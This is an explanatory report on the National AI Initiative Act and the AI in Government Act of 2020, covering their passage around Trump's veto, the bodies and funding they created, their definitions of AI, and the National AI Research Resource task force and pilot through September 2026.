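# The AI laws of Donald Trump's first term: the National AI Initiative Act and the AI in Government Act

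## How did the two laws pass, and what was Trump's part in them?

Two bills on artificial intelligence became United States law in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. The AI in Government Act of 2020 deals with how federal agencies use AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Initiative Act) organises federal support for AI research, technical standards and education. Both instruct the government and do not regulate private AI companies. Harris (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for Congress's research service, counted at least four laws with AI provisions from the Congress of 2019–2020, including one on research into deepfakes and one on export finance.

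Both laws passed as small parts of very large bills. Trump signed the spending bill that contained the AI in Government Act on 27 December 2020. He vetoed the defence bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act, but Congress overrode his veto on 1 January 2021.

### Orders, statutes and money

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, a signed instruction that needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it just as easily. Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on AI safety and agencies' use of AI, in October 2023, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches a sunset, a date in the text when a provision expires. To "codify" a policy is to move it from an order or practice into statute.

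Trump issued two executive orders on AI in his first term. Order 13859, of February 2019, launched the American AI Initiative, under which agencies were to favour AI in their research budgets, open up data and computing power, work on technical standards, train workers and cooperate with allies. Order 13960, of December 2020, set out nine principles for agencies' own use of AI, such as accuracy, security and accountability, and required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Later presidents could have revoked the orders, but both stayed in effect after his term. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, still listed them among the sources of current federal AI requirements.

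An authorization permits a programme and sets a sum for it, but only an appropriation provides the money. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech reported that Congress had "appropriated" $400 million to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, through the Initiative Act. Congress had only authorized it. According to the summary in the U.S. Congress' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*, the defence bill "does not provide budget authority". The same applies to the $4.8 billion that the blog reported for the National Science Foundation and the $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy. The three sums total about $6.4 billion, all of which depended on later spending bills.

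Members of Congress attach small bills to large ones because there is little time for floor debate, and one determined senator can delay a free-standing bill for weeks. The yearly defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the yearly spending bills almost always pass, so members add whatever they have ready to them. A president must accept or reject the whole bill, so a signature or a veto is poor evidence of what the president thought about any one part.

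### The Initiative Act and the defence bill

Proposals for a single federal AI initiative had been before Congress since 2019. Two senators, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, sponsored an early version, S. 1558. They also co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus, according to *Policy Update National AI RD Strategic Plan* from HFES, a professional society for human-factors engineers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, a 2019 draft, is an amendment that Heinrich intended to propose to that year's defence bill, the NDAA.

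The National AI Initiative Act began as a House bill, H.R. 6216. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced it on 12 March 2020 with Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as its first sponsors. The bill already contained much of the later law: an Initiative Office in the White House, a committee of agencies, an outside advisory committee, a network of research institutes, and work programmes for NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020* put the bill's proposed funding at nearly $6.5 billion over five years.

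LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) records that H.R. 6216 died in committee. By then, Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, had offered its contents as an amendment to the NDAA while the House Armed Services Committee was revising the draft before sending it to the full House. The Initiative Act was therefore in the bill before the floor debate opened. It stands as Division E in the text that the House called up on 20 July 2020, printed in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020). The drafters wrote that the act had "four divisions" but listed five, which suggests that Division E was a late addition. The House did add a smaller AI item on the floor. As the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA*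 (2020) explains, Conor Lamb, a Democrat, and Mike Garcia, a Republican, won an amendment for an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and ocean agency.

The House passed the defence bill on 21 July by 295 votes to 125, and the Senate passed its own version by voice vote on 16 November. Negotiators from both chambers then settled a common text, the conference report. The most visible change to the AI part between March and December concerned computing power. H.R. 6216 had provided only for a GAO report on researchers' computational needs. The final act created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared system of computing and data for researchers. The task force came from another bill, which Democrats Anna Eshoo and Mikie Sherrill and Republican Anthony Gonzalez had introduced on 4 June, according to Inside Tech Media's *Bipartisan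 Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020).

After the House approved the conference report in December, Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate Commerce Committee and the Armed Services Committees for their contributions (House Science Committee, *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage of AI Initiative*, 2020). The Hill's *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020) reports that nearly twenty committees had to sign off on Division E, which took up 63 of the bill's 4,517 pages. The Senate approved the conference report 84 to 13 on 11 December, and the bill went to Trump the same day.

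### The veto of 23 December

Trump had said he would veto the bill unless Congress used it to repeal Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. He vetoed it on 23 December, even though both chambers had passed it by margins large enough to override a veto, as Axios' *Trump defies Congress, vetoes $740 billion defense spending bill* (2020) pointed out.

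The Congressional Record (2020) prints Trump's message to the House in full. In it, he called the bill a "gift" to China and Russia. He complained first that it made no meaningful change to Section 230, which he called a threat to national security and to elections. He also objected to renaming military bases, to a cap on the military construction money that a president can redirect in an emergency, and to an amendment that he thought would slow the spread of 5G mobile networks, especially in rural areas. His last complaint was that the bill limited his power to withdraw troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea, a limit he considered unconstitutional.

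The veto message does not mention artificial intelligence or Division E. Two of the objections, on Section 230 and 5G, concern technology, but neither involves anything in the Initiative Act. We therefore can't infer from the veto whether Trump liked the AI provisions, only that he was willing to lose them, along with the rest of the bill, over other matters.

To override a veto, each chamber needs two thirds of the members voting. The House voted 322 to 87 on 28 December, 49 votes more than it needed. The Senate voted 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, 18 more than it needed, and the bill became Public Law 116-283. The House Science Committee Republicans' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Enacted* (2020) had declared the Initiative enacted after the House vote, before the Senate acted. In it, Lucas called the Initiative "a truly bipartisan effort by the Science Committee".

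### The AI in Government Act and the spending bill

The AI in Government Act passed with less attention. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, introduced H.R. 2575 in May 2019, according to the press release *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019), archived by Vote Smart. Democrats Brian Schatz and Kamala Harris and Republicans Portman and Cory Gardner introduced the Senate companion, S. 1363, on 8 May. Both bills proposed an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, to help other agencies adopt AI. They also called for the White House budget office to issue guidance to agencies and for a federal job category for AI specialists.

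The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved S. 1363 by voice vote in November 2019. Its report, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the bill would cost around $2 million a year, for four or five new employees and a website. The House took up its version on 14 September 2020 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for uncontroversial bills that allows forty minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill passed without a recorded vote. No one spoke against it in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020).

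The Senate committee's text would have ended the new centre after ten years, and the House's text after five. Congress enacted the five-year limit.

H.R. 2575 reached the Senate's calendar on 15 September, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), but got no vote there. Congress instead included the act as Title I of Division U of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, which combined a year's government funding with pandemic relief. ThinkAdvisor's *Trump Signs CAA 2021 Package, Plans to Add Rescission Requests* (2020) gives the bill's length as 5,593 pages.

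Trump delayed signing it for several days. When he signed on 27 December, he said in the White House's *Statement on the President's Intention To Sign the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021* (2020) that he was doing so to restore unemployment benefits, stop evictions and pay for vaccines, among other things. He wanted relief payments of $2,000 per adult instead of the bill's $600, and he demanded the repeal of Section 230 and an inquiry into alleged voter fraud. He also promised to send back a "redlined version" with a formal request to cancel items he considered wasteful. Roll Call's *Trump signs massive omnibus spending, coronavirus relief package* (2020) noted that some of the foreign aid he complained about had been in his own budget request. The Democratic chair of the House Appropriations Committee said her party would reject any cancellations. Trump did not mention AI in his statement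 either. The AI title was part of an appropriations law but had no sum of its own for him to cancel.

### Whose policy was it?

On 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office, the White House announced that it had set up the Initiative Office. It said the Initiative Act had "codified into law and expanded many existing AI policies", and listed seven. It did not mention the veto. The list is fair on the whole, though its items are of different kinds.

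Five of them began in the executive branch. The five lines of effort in order 13859 became purposes and activities of the statutory Initiative. The Select Committee on AI, a body of agency heads that the White House had formed in 2018, became the interagency committee that the act requires. The White House rechartered it on 5 January 2021 with a wider membership. The yearly tally of federal AI research spending also goes back to the American AI Initiative. The National Science Foundation was already funding the first AI research institutes in the 2020 fiscal year, but Johnson and Lucas's bill that March had a whole title on such institutes, so the two branches were working on them at the same time. The White House correctly dated the regular updates of the national AI research plan to 2019, but the plan itself came from the Obama administration. Harris records that it first appeared in 2016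 with seven priorities and that the 2019 edition added an eighth.

The White House described the remaining two as "expanded to include" something new, and in both cases Congress added the new part. NIST had written a plan for federal work on AI standards in August 2019, as Order 13859 instructed, and Congress added a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems. The order had also told agencies to open up data and computing, to which Congress added the plan for a National AI Research Resource. Several other parts of the act are missing from the list, including the outside Advisory Committee, a study of AI's effect on the workforce, the NOAA centre and the Energy Department's research programme.

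The AI in Government Act seems to have influenced the administration as well as being influenced by it. GSA created its AI Center of Excellence in October 2019, five months after the bills appeared, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that it did so "in response to this legislation". Supporters spoke of "codifying" the center because it already existed when the House voted. Michael Cloud, the Texas Republican who managed the House debate for his party, praised order 13859 but said it had not set the accountability or governing policies that agencies needed for their own AI tools. Trump's order 13960 partly filled that gap in December 2020, after the House had passed the bill. The administration had one direct link to the bill through Meadows, its Republican sponsor, who had left Congress in March 2020 to become Trump's chief of staff.

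Trump's administration can reasonably claim credit for much of the policy in the Initiative Act, but members of both parties in Congress wrote and negotiated the statute, then passed it again over his veto. Trump can claim credit for signing the AI in Government Act, though he signed the bill that contained it for other reasons.

Later accounts are often unclear about how the Initiative Act became law. In January 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which was set up under the act, drafted *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump* for the incoming administration. Its first sentence cites the correct law, Public Law 116-283, but says the act was "signed into law by President Donald J. Trump on December 20, 2019". The date is wrong, because Johnson and Lucas did not introduce their bill until the following March. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial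 Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* gives the date as 1 January 2021. Trump also did not sign the act, because Congress enacted it over his veto. The committee most likely confused two defence bills, since the White House's *Bill Announcement* (2019) confirms that Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, Public Law 116-92, on 20 December 2019.

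## What did the National AI Initiative Act set up, and what is left of it?

The National AI Initiative Act set up an office, two standing committees, a temporary task force and several research programmes within the federal government. Nearly all of the act remains in force, but its main funding authorizations ended in 2025 and at least one of its committees shows little sign of activity. Its provisions are in chapter 119 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), except for the instructions to NIST, which Congress put into that agency's own statute.

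The Act directs the President to run a National AI Initiative with four purposes: to keep the United States ahead in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare workers for AI, and to coordinate research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

The Act places no duties on companies that build AI. It mentions them only as research partners, grant applicants and parties to consult, and a company that takes no federal money can ignore it. It does place many duties on the government. GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach as of July 2025, and at least 18 come from this Act.

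### The Initiative Office

The Director of OSTP, the White House science office, must "establish or designate" the Initiative Office and appoint its head. The office has four duties:

- give technical and administrative support to the Act's two standing committees;
- act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities and states;
- consult the public regularly, including civil rights and disability rights groups;
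- spread the technologies and expertise that come out of the Initiative to other agencies.

The office cannot regulate anyone or direct another agency's work or spending. The Act calls for "sufficient staff", some of them on loan from other agencies, but sets no minimum and authorizes no money for the office. Its size therefore depends on how much the White House supports it.

OSTP founded the office on 12 January 2021. FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* names its founding director as Lynne Parker, who was also deputy chief technology officer of the United States. The White House described the office as "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy, a broader role than the statute describes. Michael Kratsios, then the chief technology officer, predicted that the office would be integral to federal AI work "for many years to come".

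Under Biden, the Initiative Office worked with the Department of Commerce to recruit the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. In draft advice from January 2025, the committee urged the incoming Trump administration to "fully staff and resource" the office, which suggests it was short of people by then. The committee also wanted the office's director to report to a chief technology officer, a post it suggested Trump fill as he had in his first term.

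Parker returned to OSTP in 2025 and left again the same year. Kratsios has been OSTP's Director since March 2025, so the law now requires him to appoint a head of the Initiative Office.

In September 2025, GAO listed the office among ten executive-branch groups with a role in overseeing federal AI. The listing is good evidence that the office still exists in law. Its entry describes a director and staff on loan from other agencies, as the statute prescribes, but it is weak evidence that anyone works there because it does not name the director or give the number of staff. OSTP officials declined to meet GAO's auditors but sent written comments.

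Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, an account from June 2026 of who was leading AI policy, does not mention the office at all. It describes a shifting group:

- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had just imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic;
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had handled safety concerns that Amazon raised about Anthropic;
- Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff;
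- Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who was carrying on the work of two departing advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan;
- Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who was in open dispute with Bessent over the administration's response.

OSTP still matters for research policy. It led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing that January. But neither Axios nor GAO identifies a director of the Initiative Office, so its staffing in 2026 is unclear. According to Axios, the people coordinating AI policy in June 2026 drew their influence from other posts.

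### The interagency committee and its plan

The Act's second body, the Select Committee on AI, brings together the agencies that fund or use AI research. OSTP's Director co-chairs it with a representative who changes each year and comes from the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Department of Energy.

Every year the committee must propose a coordinated AI research budget to the White House budget office. Within 90 days of the President's budget request, it must also send fifteen congressional committees a report that breaks down spending by agency.

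The committee's largest task is to write a strategic plan for AI research, with goals, priorities and metrics for judging progress. The first plan under the Act was due by 1 January 2023, and the committee must update it at least every three years. The last edition came out in 2023, so the next update was due in 2026.

Work on a successor plan began early. NSF asked the public for comments in April 2025 on what it called a 2025 plan, and the AI Action Plan recommended in July that OSTP lead its publication. The House Science Committee's briefing paper of January 2026 mentions both steps but no finished plan. The delay also affects the Advisory Committee, which is supposed to measure the Initiative's progress against the plan's metrics.

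### The Advisory Committee

The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Advisory Committee's members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. The committee advises the President and the Initiative Office on thirteen topics, including American competitiveness, the balance of research funding, workers displaced by technology, and legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. It also advises them on the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". The Act does not define that term, which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A subcommittee advises the President on AI in law enforcement, including police use of facial recognition.

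Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an advisory committee normally ends after two years unless the government renews it. Congress exempted this committee from that rule, so an administration cannot end it by letting it expire. However, the exemption does not require the committee to meet, and the National AI Initiative Act sets no schedule for meetings, only for reports, which are due at least every three years.

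The National AI Advisory Committee's first report was due by 1 January 2022, but the Commerce Department did not appoint the first 27 members until 14 April that year. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic, along with academics, civil society researchers and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, a nonprofit, chaired the committee.

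The first members of the National AI Advisory Committee had terms of up to three years (Hoffman, *Commerce Department Names National AI Advisory Panel Members; Don Graves Quoted*, 2022), which would have run out by April 2025. In September 2024 the Commerce Department added four members with three-year terms, renewable once (ExecutiveGov, *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members*, 2024). Unless the department reappointed or replaced the first members, only these four would be left, with terms lasting until September 2027.

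The second Trump administration has not closed the AI advisory committee. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* records that the Secretary ended fourteen discretionary committees in February 2025 and that four others lapsed that September, but it lists the AI committee without marking it as terminated.

But there is little sign that the committee is working. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated on 22 July 2026, listed no upcoming meetings or current members, and readers had to request the members' names by email. NIST was still inviting nominations and had added that members might be asked for advice on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan.

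### The research institutes and the NIST framework

The Act requires NSF to build a network of AI research institutes if Congress funds it. Each institute focuses on either one sector, such as health or agriculture, or a general problem, such as making AI trustworthy. It must involve both public and private organizations, and all funding recipients must be based in the United States. Other agencies can also fund institutes.

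A White House statement in January 2021 listed precision agriculture and extreme weather prediction among the institutes' subjects. Awards last five years, and an agency can extend them for five more after a competitive review. An award from 2025 could run until 2030 without new authorization, as long as Congress keeps funding it in its yearly spending bills. GAO counted the programme as a current requirement in 2025.

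The instruction to NIST has probably had the most influence outside government. Section 5301 of the Act ordered the agency to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems by 1 January 2023, and to update it periodically. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress specified much of its content:

- standards and best practices for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks;
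- common definitions of properties such as explainability, safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and bias;
- case studies of organizations putting the framework into practice.

The framework cannot require anyone to use a particular product. But it has some force inside the Department of Energy, because the Act requires the Secretary of Energy to review the department's policies on AI risk and, where necessary, issue policies consistent with the framework.

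The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's paper still described this as a recommendation. NIST could legally make those cuts because section 5301 mentions none of the three subjects, but it would still have to cover fairness and bias, which the statute lists among the properties that the framework must define.

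### The money

The two largest authorizations went to NSF and the Department of Energy. NSF's rises by 5 percent a year and the Energy Department's by 7 percent.

| Fiscal year | NSF ($ million) | Department of Energy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868.00 | 200.00 |
| 2022 | 911.40 | 214.00 |
| 2023 | 956.97 | 228.98 |
| 2024 | 1,004.82 | 245.00 |
| 2025 | 1,055.06 | 262.16 |
| **Total** | **4,796.25** | **1,150.14** |

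NSF's money was for research, teaching, new university posts and fellowships in technology ethics. The Energy Department's uses included better scientific simulations, specialised computer hardware and methods for testing whether AI systems are safe. The Act authorized $10 million for the weather agency's AI centre, for 2021 only. Chapter 119 also contains a veterans' health research programme (section 9462), but it comes from the Energy Act of 2020, so its sums do not belong in these totals.

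None of these figures shows what the agencies spent. An agency's total for AI research would not show its spending under the Act either, because NSF and the Energy Department can also fund such research under their older general powers. The place to look is the interagency committee's yearly report to Congress, which must summarise the Initiative's budget for two years at a time. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) covers a newer promise, made as the White House expected overall research funding to fall in 2027. That $5 billion does not measure spending under the Act.

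Both five-year authorizations ended with fiscal year 2025, on 30 September 2025, but the programmes did not. NSF's Director still has a legal duty to fund AI research, and Congress can appropriate money without a current authorization. For fiscal year 2026, it gave up to $10 million to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although no statute yet established the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. When the authorizations lapsed, supporters lost a current statement from Congress of how much the work should cost, which they could have cited in each year's budget negotiations.

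### The end date and the search for a renewal

The Initiative ends on 1 January 2031, ten years after the Act became law. The sunset clause covers "the Initiative established in this chapter", and it is less clear what else would end with it. The Initiative Office and the interagency committee would lose their purpose, since they exist to serve the Initiative. The institutes, the weather agency's AI centre and NIST's framework have no end date of their own. GAO's list likewise attaches the 2031 date to the President's duty to carry out the Initiative, but not to the duties of NIST or the Advisory Committee.

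The House Science Committee held its January 2026 hearing, with Kratsios as the only witness, partly to prepare for reauthorizing the Act. In June the committee approved ten AI bills, but its summaries do not describe any of them as renewing the Initiative.

The closest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. According to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), it was introduced on 18 June and approved in committee on 25 June. The vote was 29 to 0. The bill would add NIST's testing centre to the Initiative Act as a new section 5304, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation.

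The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) keeps the Act's original approach. Companies could agree to have their systems tested, but the centre would have no power to regulate them. The text authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew his amendment until the right figure was clearer.

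The bill would not change the 2031 end date or renew the expired authorizations. The new centre it would add to the Act would expire five years after the bill became law. Since the bill was still in committee in June 2026, the centre would outlast the Initiative.

### Two definitions of artificial intelligence

The Initiative Act and the AI in Government Act define AI differently. The Initiative Act defines it as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments, to meet objectives set by humans. Under this definition, the system takes in information from machines and people, turns it into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options.

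The AI in Government Act borrows its definition from the defence law for fiscal year 2019, which lists five kinds of AI. A system needs to fit only one of them:

- it copes with unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or improves by learning from data;
- it solves tasks that call for human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities;
- its designers meant it to think or act like a human;
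- it is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a mental task;
- its designers meant it to act rationally, as a software agent or robot does when it pursues a goal.

The 2019 list is broader and looser than the Initiative Act's definition. A scheduling program that follows rules written by hand could qualify under the list because it solves a planning task, but it would fit the Act's definition less easily because it does not build models from the information it receives. Chatbots also fall comfortably within the list. The Act does not mention generated text or images, so to bring a chatbot under its definition, a lawyer would have to treat the chatbot's answer as a prediction, recommendation or decision.

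Later drafters have often chosen the Initiative Act's definition of AI. Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, cited it and repeated it almost word for word, as the notes in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) show. The statutory definition was unchanged in that edition. H.R. 9363 would keep it and add separate definitions of an AI model and an AI system. An AI standards bill from the Senate Commerce Committee adopts it by reference, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), introduced by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, cites the same section.

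The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a recent draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, uses both definitions. Unlike the Initiative Act, it would put duties on the largest AI developers, including transparency rules and outside audits. Its own definition takes four of the five items in the 2019 list almost word for word. The draft would also add NIST's testing centre to the Initiative Act, where the other definition applies. If Congress passed it in that form, the audit rules and the testing centre would use different legal definitions of "artificial intelligence".

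## What did the research resource task force propose, and what was built?

The National AI Initiative Act ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) but did not create the resource itself. A task force delivered the plan in January 2023 and estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. Congress had not written the NAIRR into law by early September 2026, but NSF has run a pilot since January 2024. In September 2026, NSF announced who would run a longer-term version.

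### The gap between companies and universities

Training a large AI model takes a lot of computing power and data. Large companies, national laboratories and a few rich universities hold most of both. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), collects published estimates of the cost of training a language model. A model with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, cost about $50,000 to train, and one with 1.5 billion cost about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

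Researchers could already apply for time on public supercomputers, but the NAIRR Task Force (2022) found in its interim report that many of these machines were full or oversubscribed. Access to data was a separate obstacle. Federal agencies hold health, transport, weather and census records that AI researchers could use, but a researcher who wants restricted data often has to negotiate a one-off agreement with the agency, and universities are short of staff who can negotiate these agreements.

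The task force blamed unequal access for a "brain drain" from universities to a small set of companies. It also linked access to the field's lack of racial and ethnic diversity. Of the new AI PhDs living in the United States in 2020, about 7 percent were Hispanic and 2 percent Black, but these figures don't show that a shortage of computing caused the lack of diversity.

### What Congress asked for

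Section 5106 of the Act required NSF to set up the task force in coordination with OSTP. Under the U.S. Code, it was to "investigate the feasibility and advisability" of a NAIRR and propose a roadmap. It had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations.

Congress listed nine subjects for the roadmap, including who would own and govern the resource, its technical requirements, how researchers could reach government data, how to protect security, privacy and civil rights, and how to pay for it. The task force had no power to carry out its recommendations. It had to give the President and Congress an interim and a final report, and disband within 90 days of the final one.

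NSF and OSTP launched the task force on 10 June 2021. Lynne Parker, the founding director of the Initiative Office, co-chaired it with an NSF official until August 2022. The members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business, and Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The task force held eleven public meetings and consulted 65 experts.

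### The plan

The interim report of May 2022 described the general design and left the details for later. The final report, published on 24 January 2023, concluded that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable. The report set four goals for it: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of AI researchers, improve the country's research capacity and advance trustworthy AI. In the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), Alexander Macgillivray, a deputy chief technology officer, welcomed the report as "a path" to a fairer research system.

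The NAIRR Task Force wanted universities, federal laboratories and companies to supply computers, data and software that researchers would reach through a single website, rather than have the government build one giant computer centre. The final report replaced the interim report's proposed board of governors with a steering committee of senior agency officials, which would set the strategy and be chaired by the director of the Initiative Office. Most members wanted NSF to be the home agency. NSF would oversee an independent operator outside government, which would run the website, support users and link the suppliers' systems.

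Most users would be researchers, teachers and students at American institutions, though small businesses with certain federal research grants would also qualify. Someone who wanted about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a class for a semester, would fill in a short form and hear back within two weeks. Larger requests would go to expert panels that met quarterly. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their own research grants.

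At full size, the NAIRR would give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each per year on a machine with four GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. It could instead serve half as many people and let up to 120 teams a year work on projects the size of GPT-3.

| Part of the budget | Six-year cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $2.25 billion | Computers, cloud time, data, software and training, including the cost of running them |
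| Operator | $370 million | Website, user support, data curation, technical development and governance |
| Evaluation | $30 million | Outside reviews of performance |
| **Total** | **$2.65 billion** | |

The task force rounded the total down to $2.6 billion. It started from what one agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and how far demand had exceeded supply. It calculated that meeting the demand would have taken about $53 million for every 1,000 users. It then added the cost of data, software and training, and allowed for rapid growth in the number of AI researchers. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a typical NAIRR user would need about as much computing as that agency's past users did.

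### Two objections: cloud companies and privacy

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study the social effects of technology, objected early in their comment to the task force, *Democratize AI?* (2021). They argued that for years to come the government could only license the infrastructure from the large technology companies that already dominated AI, so a project meant to spread power would pay the firms that held it. The two groups wanted the launch paused, according to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

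The task force went ahead and did not respond to the two groups by name in its reports, but several of its design choices bear on their complaint. The NAIRR would combine commercial cloud services with machines at universities and federal laboratories. Once fully running, it would have at least 18 suppliers, chosen in competitions every two years. Each round would include at least six awards, none above $200 million.

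These rules would have stopped one company from winning all the money, but they were fairly loose. Each round was worth $750 million, so a single supplier could have won more than a quarter of it. The operator was also supposed to sign at least one contract with a commercial cloud company at the start. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024), Sarah Myers West of AI Now criticized the full-scale proposal as essentially a set of licensing contracts for cloud firms, the largest of which belong to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

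The other worry was privacy. Records about patients, taxpayers or benefit claimants could be valuable for research, but someone might identify individuals in them even after an agency had removed the names. People who answered the task force's first request for comments raised privacy, civil liberties, safety and the oversight of AI research.

The NAIRR Task Force proposed two zones for data. NAIRR-Open would hold ordinary research data behind a simple login. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, which only vetted researchers could use, on approved projects and under monitoring. An ethics board would advise on which research and datasets to accept, and every user would take privacy training each year. The task force expected to open the NAIRR with public data only, because the legal work on sensitive data would take longer. That order was sensible, but it postponed the hardest part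 of the privacy problem.

### From the plan to the pilot

The task force asked Congress to authorize and fund the NAIRR in 2023, and attached a draft bill. As a stopgap, it suggested that NSF could give researchers access to existing computers and datasets right away, then wind this down when the full system opened in its second year.

The government built the stopgap first. Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a pilot, and NSF launched it in January 2024, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* recounts. Trump revoked the order a year later, but the pilot continued and by then had other support. NSF's 2025 call for an operator, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, reports that 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners contributed computing, data, AI models and expertise in kind.

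Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. A company that donates computing time is not collecting the public subsidy that AI Now and Data & Society feared. But researchers still depend on what such companies choose to offer, and a donor can withdraw more easily than a contractor can.

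Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also backed the NAIRR. According to NSF, the plan recommended creating an operations center, and NSF published its call for one on 2 September 2025. By then, NSF's goals for the NAIRR were close to the task force's, except that NSF had dropped "increase diversity of talent" and now spoke of expanding the AI workforce and training the next generation of researchers and teachers. Government Executive reports that since April 2025 NSF had been cancelling grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity.

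In its first 18 months, the pilot connected more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states with AI resources. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects, thousands of "innovators and students" and more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

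Those numbers are good evidence of demand, but they don't measure how much useful research came out of the pilot or how much of that research would have happened anyway. The task force had wanted an outside evaluator to estimate the latter by comparing actual results with those expected without the NAIRR.

### The Operations Center and its $35 million

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the NAIRR Operations Center, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The task force's timetable had allowed one year to choose an operator, but the choice came more than three and a half years after the final report. Task force member Stanzione still runs the Texas center, and Frank Würthwein, who directs the Operations Center, had briefed the task force in 2021.

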